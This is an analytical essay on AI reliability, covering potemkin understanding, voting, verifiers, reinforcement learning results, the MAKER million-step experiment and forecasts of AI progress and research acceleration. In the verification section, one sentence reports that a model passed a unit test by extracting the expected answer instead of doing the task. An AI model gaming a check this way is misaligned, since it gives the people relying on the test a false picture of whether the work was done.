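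Even after a complete retest, people could still disagree about which competence is relevant. A model that can state that a car must be at the car wash to be washed knows that fact. But planning an errand also requires noticing that the fact matters without being told, and a user who knew which fact to mention wouldn't need the advice. The failure therefore looks like a real gap in planning ability, even though the model knows the fact.

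### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that exams designed for people can't establish whether a model understands a concept. They define an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that sorts possible examples into valid and invalid, with *f*\* as the correct one. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions *S* that no person could answer correctly while misunderstanding the concept:

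$$\text{if } f(x)=f^*(x)\text{ for every }x\in S,\ \text{then } f=f^*$$

A keystone, a set of questions that tests whether someone understands a concept, only has to rule out the misunderstandings that people actually have. A model that misunderstands the concept in a different way may pass the test anyway. Researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages said to have impressed Catherine the Great.

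"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to recognise examples, write their own and edit existing ones. The "potemkin rate" is the share of questions in these tasks that a model got wrong after defining the concept correctly.

| | Recognise | Write | Edit |
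|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| All seven models | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The rates for recognising examples are doubled so that guessing scores 1, so the overall 0.55 means about 28% of those answers were wrong. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) notes that DeepSeek's R1 is built on V3 and adds reinforcement learning, so comparing the two models also gives a rough test of the reward explanation. The extra training made R1 much better at mathematics but no better overall at applying these concepts.

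Critics object that people also memorise definitions they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues answer with examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept wouldn't make. But they didn't give the test to people, so it is unclear whether a correct definition is reliable evidence of understanding even in humans. Some of the labels are also debatable, since experts had to judge which psychological biases appeared in 40 Reddit posts.

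The measure also counts every error as a misunderstanding. A model that understood a concept perfectly but slipped on 10% of the recognition questions would have a potemkin rate of 0.2. The definition assumes that a model has one fixed interpretation, which isn't true of a model that answers the same question differently on different attempts. Repeating each question would help separate slips from stable misconceptions.

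In a further test, each model wrote an example and then judged, in a separate conversation, whether it fitted the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, and R1 only 2%. R1's wrong answers may therefore come from stable misconceptions, or from disagreements with the people who labelled the examples. A second self-check makes this less clear, because R1 disagreed about 25% of the time with its own answers to questions it had written.

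The paper's opening example looks more like a lapse. GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme, wrote a line that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't. It failed only at the writing, and because it wasn't a reasoning model, it couldn't try out a rhyme in a draft before committing to it.

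## Methods that raise reliability

Most methods that raise reliability address errors that vary between attempts. When a model repeats the same mistake, the correction has to come from outside the model, such as from a proof checker, a test or further training.

### Majority voting

The simplest method is to ask the same question several times and take the most common answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model picks the right one with probability *p*, independently on each attempt. A majority of five votes is right with probability

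$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}p^j(1-p)^{5-j}$$

| One attempt | Five votes | 25 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 98% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |

Voting makes a model's most common answer more likely to be its final one, so it reduces variance but not bias. More votes can lower a model's overall score. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly in half of a test and a 40% chance in the other half. Its accuracy rises from 55% with a single answer to 58% with five votes, falls to 57% with 25, and approaches 50% as the number of votes grows.

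Voting tolerates more wrong attempts when a question has many possible answers, because the right answer only has to be more common than any single wrong one. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the small open model Qwen3-4B, before any reinforcement learning, on 120 AIME problems with 16 attempts at each. A single attempt was right 10% of the time, while the most common answer was right on 20 problems, or 17%. But the model had found the right answer at least once on 36 problems, so voting rejected a correct answer on 16 of them.

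Voting improves accuracy less when attempts are correlated. Attempts are sampled independently, but they share the model's misconceptions and its interpretation of the question. Suppose each of five attempts is right 70% of the time. If the attempts are fully independent, the majority vote is right 84% of the time. If all five give the same answer on half of the questions and are independent on the rest, the vote is right 77% of the time. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. Rewording the prompt between attempts or mixing models from different companies can reduce the overlap, though models from different companies also share many mistakes.

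Voting over five answers takes about five times as much computation as generating one. A program must also be able to tell whether the answers match, so voting works better for numerical answers than for essays.

### Verification

A good checker can help a model solve problems that it usually gets wrong. If the checker accepts every right answer and nothing else, the model needs only one success in *k* attempts, and the chance of at least one is pass@k. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts and a 99% chance in 44. If every attempt fails, the checker accepts nothing, so the user knows that the model has failed. The method requires extra attempts and checking, so it is worthwhile where checking is much easier than solving. It can't help with a problem that the model never solves.

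Mathematics has the strictest checkers. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes a proof in a formal language, and a program tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier results, so a persuasive but invalid argument doesn't pass. Even if nobody has to read the proof, someone still has to read the formal statement, because the program can't check whether it is the theorem its author had in mind. For example, 2 − 3 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers, so the claim that *a* − *b* is never negative is true there, although it is false in ordinary arithmetic.

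Unit tests, a weaker check, run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A program is very unlikely to pass a thorough set by luck, but the tests cover only the cases their author thought of. A sorting program that deletes repeated entries will pass every test whose lists have no repeats. If a test's expected output is wrong, the test rejects every correct program, and further attempts only make the model more likely to find a program with the same fault. A capable model may also pass the test without doing the task, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it extracted the expected answer in METR's evaluation.

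Where no program can check an answer, developers often use another model. Suppose this checker accepts every right answer but also a share *f* of the wrong ones. An accepted answer is then right with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

If a checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, and the model solves the problem 10% of the time, 69% of accepted answers are right. If the model solves it only 1% of the time, the figure is 17%. More attempts make it more likely that the checker accepts an answer, but not that the accepted answer is right. A model used as a checker is therefore least dependable on hard problems, where nearly all the answers it checks are wrong.

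Asking a model to judge the same reasoning several times helps only with its random errors. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a small DeepSeek model judge mathematical reasoning repeatedly, and compared the results of requiring any, most or all of its verdicts to be favourable. Requiring all of them lets fewer bad arguments through but rejects more good ones. None of the three rules catches a flaw that the judge misses every time. Debate between models has a similar weakness, since their messages can be persuasive but wrong (*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, 2026).

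### Reinforcement learning

Verification at the time of use takes many attempts for every question, whereas reinforcement learning makes the repeated attempts during training. This training moves success from pass@k to pass@1, so a problem that the model used to solve once in ten attempts may become one that it usually solves on the first.

In the GRPO method described earlier, a success counts for more the rarer it is. If a share *p* of the attempts in a group succeeded, each success gets a weight of

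$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

and each failure gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. One success in a group of eight has a weight of about +2.6 and each of the seven failures −0.4. When the model's success rate is 1%, all eight fail 92% of the time, which leaves nothing to reinforce.

It is unclear whether reinforcement learning gives a model any new ability. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the untrained base models overtook them when each model had tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share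 of problems solved on a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

Zhang and colleagues found the same crossing in 2026 with Qwen3-4B and a version they had trained themselves:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% |
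| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |

Yue and colleagues conclude that the reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) was already within the base models' reach, and that the training narrows the range of problems a model can solve. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the loss to problems that the base model rarely solves. This fits the arithmetic above, since groups of attempts at such problems seldom contain a success to reinforce.

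Their evidence that the base model could already do this reasoning is more limited than the pass@k results. One analysis measures the probability the base model assigns to the trained model's solutions, but it covers only two problems. Another is a manual check of the AIME problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time. Six of these could be judged, and the base model produced at least one sound solution for five of them.

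Lucky guesses further complicate the comparison. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would hit the right one within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt only if the reasoning was also correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The advantage was much less clear on two easier sets of problems and absent on Minerva. They used the DeepSeek model to judge the reasoning, and it may have favoured the fuller explanations that trained models write. Yue and colleagues also saw base models overtake trained ones, given enough attempts, in programming. Guessing can't explain that result, because a lucky guess rarely passes the tests.

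Other results suggest that training can add ability. Wen and colleagues cite *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), whose model kept its lead over the base model at up to 1,024 attempts, including on recent programming problems. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that models learned to combine operations they already knew, which is a new skill. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that a curriculum can take a model beyond its base model's limits. Arranging problems so that the model always has some successes to learn from would at least address the groups of attempts that all fail.

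Zhang and colleagues examined which of the trained model's token choices mattered. They let the base model write each solution, but used the trained model's next token wherever the two models' top-ranked tokens differed. This replaced about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1 from training. The mixture also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. The mixture's lead over the base model could be due to chance, and the researchers don't claim that it found reasoning the base model lacked.

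They also tested whether training only makes a model's preferred answers more frequent. If so, sharpening the base model's probabilities directly should work about as well. Sharpening recovered only 18% of the gain on MATH-500 and brought no consistent improvement on AIME. The sharpened model also ended more of its AIME answers without a result (22.4% compared with 12.2%), so a better sharpening method might recover more.

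In these experiments, most of the improvement came from more reliably solving problems that the base model could already solve sometimes. The results don't show that reinforcement learning can't add ability, because the models were small by commercial standards and the companies' own training runs are probably much longer and more varied. Someone with a perfect checker and money for hundreds of attempts might do as well with the base model, but everyone else is better off with the trained one.

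Training takes a lot of computation, although every later use benefits from it. Wen and colleagues needed 32 graphics processors for more than two weeks to repeat one published training run, and their model scored about 44% on a single attempt, compared with the reported 50%. The method also depends on answers that a program can check, a limitation that *SARL* (2026) tries to avoid.

Some reasoning faults survive training even when answers are easy to check. In Wen and colleagues' run, the model learned to answer most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those answers still rested on flawed reasoning. Training that rewards only the final answer favours sound reasoning when it leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. When a shortcut works just as well, training can reinforce it, and the model may then fail on problems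 where the shortcut doesn't work. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed what models wrote but not how they represented arithmetic errors internally.

### A million steps without an error

When errors accumulate over a long task, they need to be corrected along the way. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of correction on Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't write long reasoning before it answers.

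MAKER sends the model a separate request for every move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which goes into the next prompt. The prompt therefore never contains a long history that might distract the model.

For each move, MAKER collects answers until one of them has *k* more votes than any other. If the model is right with probability *p* and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, the winning answer is right with probability

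$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

Raising this to the power of the number of moves gives the chance of a perfect run. With an error rate of one in a thousand, roughly that of the model's shorter answers, the results are:

| Required lead *k* | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | practically zero |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 99.9% |

The required lead in votes grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task needs few extra votes per move. Voting on complete solutions would not work, because almost none of them would be right.

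Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three votes, and MAKER completed the puzzle without a mistake. This was a single run, but it involved more than three million requests, and the number of undecided moves fell with each round of voting much as the formula predicts.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but a few moves were unusually hard for the model for no apparent reason. One took 18 rounds to settle. To limit such cases, MAKER discarded any answer longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format instead of trying to repair it. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. Discarding these answers hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

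The result depends on knowing in advance how to split the task. The researchers supplied the strategy, each move had one correct answer, and each request needed only a short description of the disks. Few jobs meet these conditions. If a company asks for a plan to enter a new market, nobody can list the million small questions whose answers add up to a good plan, and voting on the answers would not correct a bad list. A single step that the model usually gets wrong is also enough to make the whole job fail. If the model is right 40% of the time on a step, requiring a three-vote lead lowers the chance of choosing the right answer to 23%.

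Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested whether models can carry out a strategy, not whether they can find one. In preliminary work, they had models propose and vote on ways to split up large multiplications, and describe the results as promising. A short program could solve either problem with very little computation, so the method's practical value depends on tasks that people can divide into small steps but can't write a program for. Processing many insurance claims under fixed rules might be one such task, if claims that need judgement go to a person.

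### Longer reasoning

Letting a model reason longer is the easiest remedy to apply, since it usually means changing one setting. It helps most when the model can use the extra reasoning to check its work, as with the mathematical tasks on Humanity's First Exam, and much less when the model has misread an image. Longer reasoning also makes responses slower and more expensive.

Longer reasoning lowers accuracy on some tasks. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes several designed to show this. In one, the model has to count a few objects despite irrelevant numbers in the prompt. The longer Claude models reasoned, the more often such details distracted them. OpenAI's models resisted the distractions better but relied too much on a problem's resemblance to familiar ones. In another task, models had to make a prediction from data, and longer reasoning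 shifted them from sensible assumptions to misleading correlations. The researchers built the tasks to expose these faults, so the results don't show how common the faults are in ordinary use.

A long answer may also be a symptom of confusion more than a cause of it. That would fit the 2026 results of Hägele and colleagues, in which unusually long answers were less consistent even though higher effort settings improved accuracy. The long answers that MAKER discarded also fit this explanation, because every request was for the same kind of simple move.

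Zhang and colleagues tested the causal question more directly by forcing the word "Wait", which models trained with reinforcement learning often write before checking a step, into the base model's solutions at fixed kinds of places. Accuracy on a single attempt fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. Under another insertion rule, all 282 solutions with six or more forced pauses were wrong, even though the trained model writes "Wait" almost six times per solution on average. The experiment shows that imitating the outward signs of careful reasoning isn't enough and that a misplaced pause can ruin a solution that was going well, though a reasoning model that has learned to check its work might cope better with such interruptions.

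A developer can test whether longer reasoning helps with a particular job by running the same tasks several times at each effort setting. If accuracy stops rising at medium effort, the money for high effort may be better spent on a second attempt and a checker.

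## What the gaps imply for future progress

People who accept all this evidence still disagree about what comes next. Some expect the reliability gaps to close within a few model generations, while others think the current approach lacks something essential. Some expect unreliability to slow the adoption of AI however capable it becomes. Others think the gaps won't stop AI from speeding up its own development.

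### The gaps are temporary

The optimistic argument has four steps:

1. Models have overcome many of the failures that critics once publicised.
2. New benchmarks built on such failures soon stop being difficult.
3. The remaining failures are of the same kind as the old ones.
4. Models will therefore overcome them too.

The second premise has considerable support. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that models saturate benchmarks almost as soon as they appear. For example, the best scores on ClockBench and on Epoch AI's furniture test more than doubled in about a year.

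Forecasters have also been too cautious. In mid-January, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best model at the end of 2026 would have a 50% time horizon of 24 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, compared with five for a model released two and a half months earlier. This increase already accounted for more than half of the doublings she had expected by December. Some of it may be measurement error, given the wide margin around the newer estimate.

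In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports a common argument that models will also come to handle the longest tasks, because a model that has learned to plan and correct errors well enough for a task of several weeks should also manage one of several months.

Critics reply that new failures of the same kind keep turning up. The Indian Express describes a variant of the car-wash question in which chatbots advised Sri Lankan engineer Anuradha Weeraman to walk to a nearby repair shop, even though he had to take his car there. Humanity's First Exam is a benchmark of elementary questions that models have failed.

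The reply is weaker than it sounds, because a determined tester can find failures at almost any error rate. A tester has to try about 50 elementary questions to find a failure if the model gets one in 50 wrong, and about 5,000 if it gets one in 5,000 wrong. Both testers can eventually fill a benchmark with failures, and the two benchmarks may make the models look equally unreliable. Reporting how many questions the testers had to try would be more informative than collecting more mistakes.

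When a model fails a question, its developer can train it on that question or correct the fault that caused the failure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the published problem about Alice's siblings but did badly on an unpublished variant. If most improvements are like this, models will stop failing the known questions but will fail new ones as often as before.

### Something is missing

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, took the opposite view in April 2026. "AI does not have general intelligence," he told the reporter whose article appeared in The Indian Express. "What it has is a lot of different skills." The argument behind this view is roughly:

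1. A system that understood a subject in general would handle its easy and unfamiliar cases as well as its practised ones.
2. Models excel at what they have practised, and fail on some easy cases outside it.
3. Their training has therefore given them many separate skills instead of general rules.
4. More training of the same kind will add skills without supplying the rules.

Researchers who think current AI systems are missing something disagree about what it is. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, suggests that the methods behind Claude Mythos work best in coding and mathematics, where programs can formally verify the results. He credits this to symbolic AI, the older approach based on explicit rules. According to The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026), Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute object to the industry's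 belief that size is enough, which they sum up as "Scale is all you need". In 2023, LeCun argued that errors accumulate as a model writes.

Bhatia's puzzle model, which failed on a board one move from the solution, most clearly illustrates the third premise. Beger and colleagues' grid puzzles also illustrate it, because models often reached the right answer using a rule nobody intended.

The best reply is that models have since done several of the things that critics offered as proof of a missing ingredient. Chollet's example in April was ARC-AGI-3, whose games no leading system had mastered. By September, GPT-6 Astra was scoring above 60% even with the less favourable harness. MAKER's million correct moves are hard to reconcile with the claim that accumulating errors doom any long piece of work. (Marcus could fairly answer that MAKER needed voting and a strategy that people had written,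 which are the kind of explicit structure he recommends.)

The ARC-AGI-3 games may simply have become one more skill, as a supporter could also argue, but this can't be tested after the fact because someone could say the same of any task a model masters. A better test is how well models do on an unfamiliar benchmark on the day it comes out, before developers have had time to prepare for it. The first scores on ARC-AGI-3 were very low, though the harness was probably part of the reason, so a fair first-day test should use the settings that a company ships.

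The last step of the argument is the weakest. Even if training produces only separate skills, models may learn to combine them, as Yuan and colleagues reported for simple operations. A large enough set of skills that combine freely would be hard to distinguish from general ability in practice.

### Reliability sets the pace of use

To decide whether to use an agent, a company needs to know how often the agent fails and what each failure costs, but not whether the agent understands anything.

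1. An agent can work unsupervised only if its failures cost less than the labour it saves.
2. In many jobs, that requires a success rate of 99% or more.
3. Well-known forecasts are based on success rates of 50% or 80% on tidy tasks.
4. AI will therefore spread through the economy more slowly than those forecasts suggest.

If an agent saves $5 on each refund it handles and a botched refund costs $500, it has to succeed more than 99% of the time to be worth using unsupervised. Marcus makes a similar point about Claude Mythos, calling a 50% success rate "a low bar" and noting that there are no data for 95% or 99%.

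Andrej Karpathy, who used to run Tesla's self-driving work, counts reliability in "nines", where 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that each further nine takes about as much work as the one before. Building a demonstration that works 90% of the time may therefore be only a small part of the work needed to make a product.

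Naam makes the most detailed case that benchmarks are misleading about real work. Among the models METR tested, the 80% horizon roughly doubled with each five-point gain on Epoch AI's general index of capability, so forecasters use the index to estimate horizons for newer models. The estimated horizons are 33 times the 16 minutes Naam calculates for OpenAI's own research tasks and 41 times the nine minutes he calculates for Google's. AI 2027, a widely read forecast from 2025, was too high by a factor of more than 100. Naam blames a selection effect, because benchmarks need tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed, which leaves out much of the mess of ordinary work.

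Naam's multiples depend partly on extrapolation and on who is timed doing the tasks. Thirty-three times 16 minutes is nearly nine hours, but the longest 80% horizon on the METR chart he shows is four hours, so more than half of the nine hours is extrapolated. METR also times skilled people who are new to a project, and Naam acknowledges that a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's task lengths assume a specialist, this difference could reduce the factor of 33 to about three.

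If the gap stayed constant, it would also only be a delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take just under three years at METR's original rate of one every 212 days. More importantly, Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If this continues, the forecasts are wrong about real work, not just early. But four months is a short time, and OpenAI's researchers may have changed the kinds of task they gave their agents. METR's original study also offers some evidence against a growing gap. According to the programming blog emptysqua.re, models struggled more than people with messy tasks but improved at similar rates on messy and tidy ones.

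Even if Naam is right about the horizons, an agent doesn't have to be reliable where checking is cheap. Suppose a person charges *h* for a job, an agent's attempt and a check of the result together cost *c*, and the person does the job whenever the agent fails. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, using it saves money when

$$c+(1-p)h<h,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad p>\frac{c}{h}$$

If an attempt and its check together cost $20, an agent is worth using on a $200 job when it succeeds more than 10% of the time. This assumes that the check catches every failure and that a failed attempt does no damage. For month-long tasks, emptysqua.re's author thinks the most important question is whether there is a "test oracle", a way to tell whether a result is right, and expects models to succeed half the time within five years on tasks that have one.

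Nobody knows how much work has such a test. Factors other than failure rates also limit use. Epoch AI asked in 2025 why people still spent so much time on emails when models could apparently do tasks that take an hour. An email is usually quicker to read than to write, so checking can't be the main obstacle. One likely obstacle is that the model lacks information the sender has, which a lower failure rate wouldn't change. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, argues in The Indian Express that most jobs combine different tasks, and that if AI automates only some of them, the worker may have more time for the rest.

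### Uneven systems can still speed up research

Some forecasters think that a model's failures with clocks and car washes matter little for the speed of AI progress. Their argument is:

1. Building better AI consists largely of programming and running experiments, which are among the things models do best.
2. Researchers can check much of this work cheaply and do the rest themselves.
3. Better models therefore speed up the research that produces still better models.

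Todd thinks agentic programming skill matters more than mathematical skill for starting such a loop. In May, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic report for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automates it.

METR then looked for this effect inside Anthropic. Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR staff examined internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. thezvi quotes the conclusions at length, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains how the result changes with the method.

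| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The index under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Naam favours something close to the first, since he thinks Anthropic was largely catching up with its rivals.

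METR attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to the use of AI in research. If the pace has doubled, this estimate implies that without AI's help Anthropic would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but it considers the 80% figure very uncertain and thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. Naam cites an analysis by Imas and Luis Garicano in which increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. A new training method can also speed up progress without AI doing any research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models.

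Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses the redactions and notes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports, so Anthropic doesn't seem to have been exaggerating its speed.

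The index may exaggerate progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's reservations, including that the index measures tasks that are easy to verify. Models trained on checkable answers should improve fastest on those tasks, so the index would overstate their overall progress. METR also warns that its estimate could be too low if further automation speeds up research again.

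The most serious objection is that parts of research which AI can't do may hold up the rest. If AI makes a share *a* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the remainder unchanged, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-a)+a/s}$$

In informal polls at Anthropic, staff using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure from a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. The formula shows how such a large individual gain could go with a much smaller overall one:

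| Share of work that AI speeds up | That part 6 times as fast | 12 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 4.0 | 5.7 | 10 |

If AI helps with 55% of the work, even infinitely fast AI can only slightly more than double the pace. Widening the range of work it can do makes a far greater difference, so unevenness in AI's abilities matters to this argument, but only unevenness across research tasks. The formula may understate the gain, because researchers can shift toward the work AI speeds up, for example by running many small experiments instead of thinking hard about one.

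The Korea Times makes a similar argument about physical bottlenecks. Los Alamos, where the scientists worked, accounted for only 4% of the cost of the Manhattan Project, while 80% went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. Cleverer physicists would have done little to reduce the cost of those plants. The comparison applies better to curing cancer than to AI research, where feedback is much faster. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in computing power, data or algorithms over the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the study and it isn't confident in that finding.

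### What would count against each view

Few of these people have made dated predictions that would test their whole argument. The table shows what each view implies for the next two years.

| View | Expected by the end of 2028 | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The gaps are temporary | Testers need far more attempts to find an elementary question that a leading model fails | New failures are as easy to find as in 2026 |
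| Something is missing | Models still start with very low scores on each unfamiliar kind of task | Models match people on several new benchmarks on the first day, with their ordinary settings |
| Reliability sets the pace of use | People still check most work in which mistakes are expensive | Companies drop those checks widely and losses don't rise |
| Uneven systems can speed up research | Capabilities keep improving at twice the earlier rate or faster | Progress returns to its earlier rate although companies use more AI in research |

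According to thezvi, Todd, a supporter of rapid acceleration, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research in mid-2027, with near-complete automation plausible by the end of that year. If people still direct most of Anthropic's research in 2028, his extrapolation will have been wrong, but progress could still continue at a doubled pace.

The evidence may be ambiguous. For example, a slowdown in progress would be weak evidence about unevenness if companies had paused training for safety reasons. Companies may also keep checking an agent's work even after the checks stop finding errors, because of legal liability.

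### Where the views are compatible

Karpathy's nines and METR's doubling horizons can describe the same progress. If the chance of failure is constant throughout a task, raising success from 90% to 99% on tasks of a fixed length requires a horizon about ten times as long, which takes roughly two years at METR's original rate. With the shallower curve that Zhao fitted to Claude Opus 4.6, the same improvement requires a horizon about 50 times as long, which takes more than three years. The gaps could therefore be temporary even if each nine takes years, and a company that needs three more nines would be right to plan for a long wait.

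Naam's figures and METR's findings at Anthropic are also compatible, even though both concern work inside AI companies. Naam measures the length of tasks that agents can complete on their own at a high success rate. Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, who can discard its bad work. OpenAI's researchers also value agents even though they often fail. Naam's evidence therefore counts against Todd's date for near-complete automation, but hardly against the doubling that METR reports. If companies come to rely on agents for research without checking their work, the accident-like failures that Hägele and colleagues expect would become more likely.

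Progress could also be rapid even if today's models are missing something. McCandlish reports METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own, as Chollet's or Marcus's view would predict. People can make those contributions for now. If faster research then led to a new method that supplied the missing ingredient, the problem would be solved sooner than the critics expected, even though they were right about today's models.

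The main disagreement is about whether the current kind of training will close the gaps or only add skills. Both views can explain why models come to do well on old benchmarks while new failures appear. The two sides expect different results when a model faces a task that nobody prepared it for.
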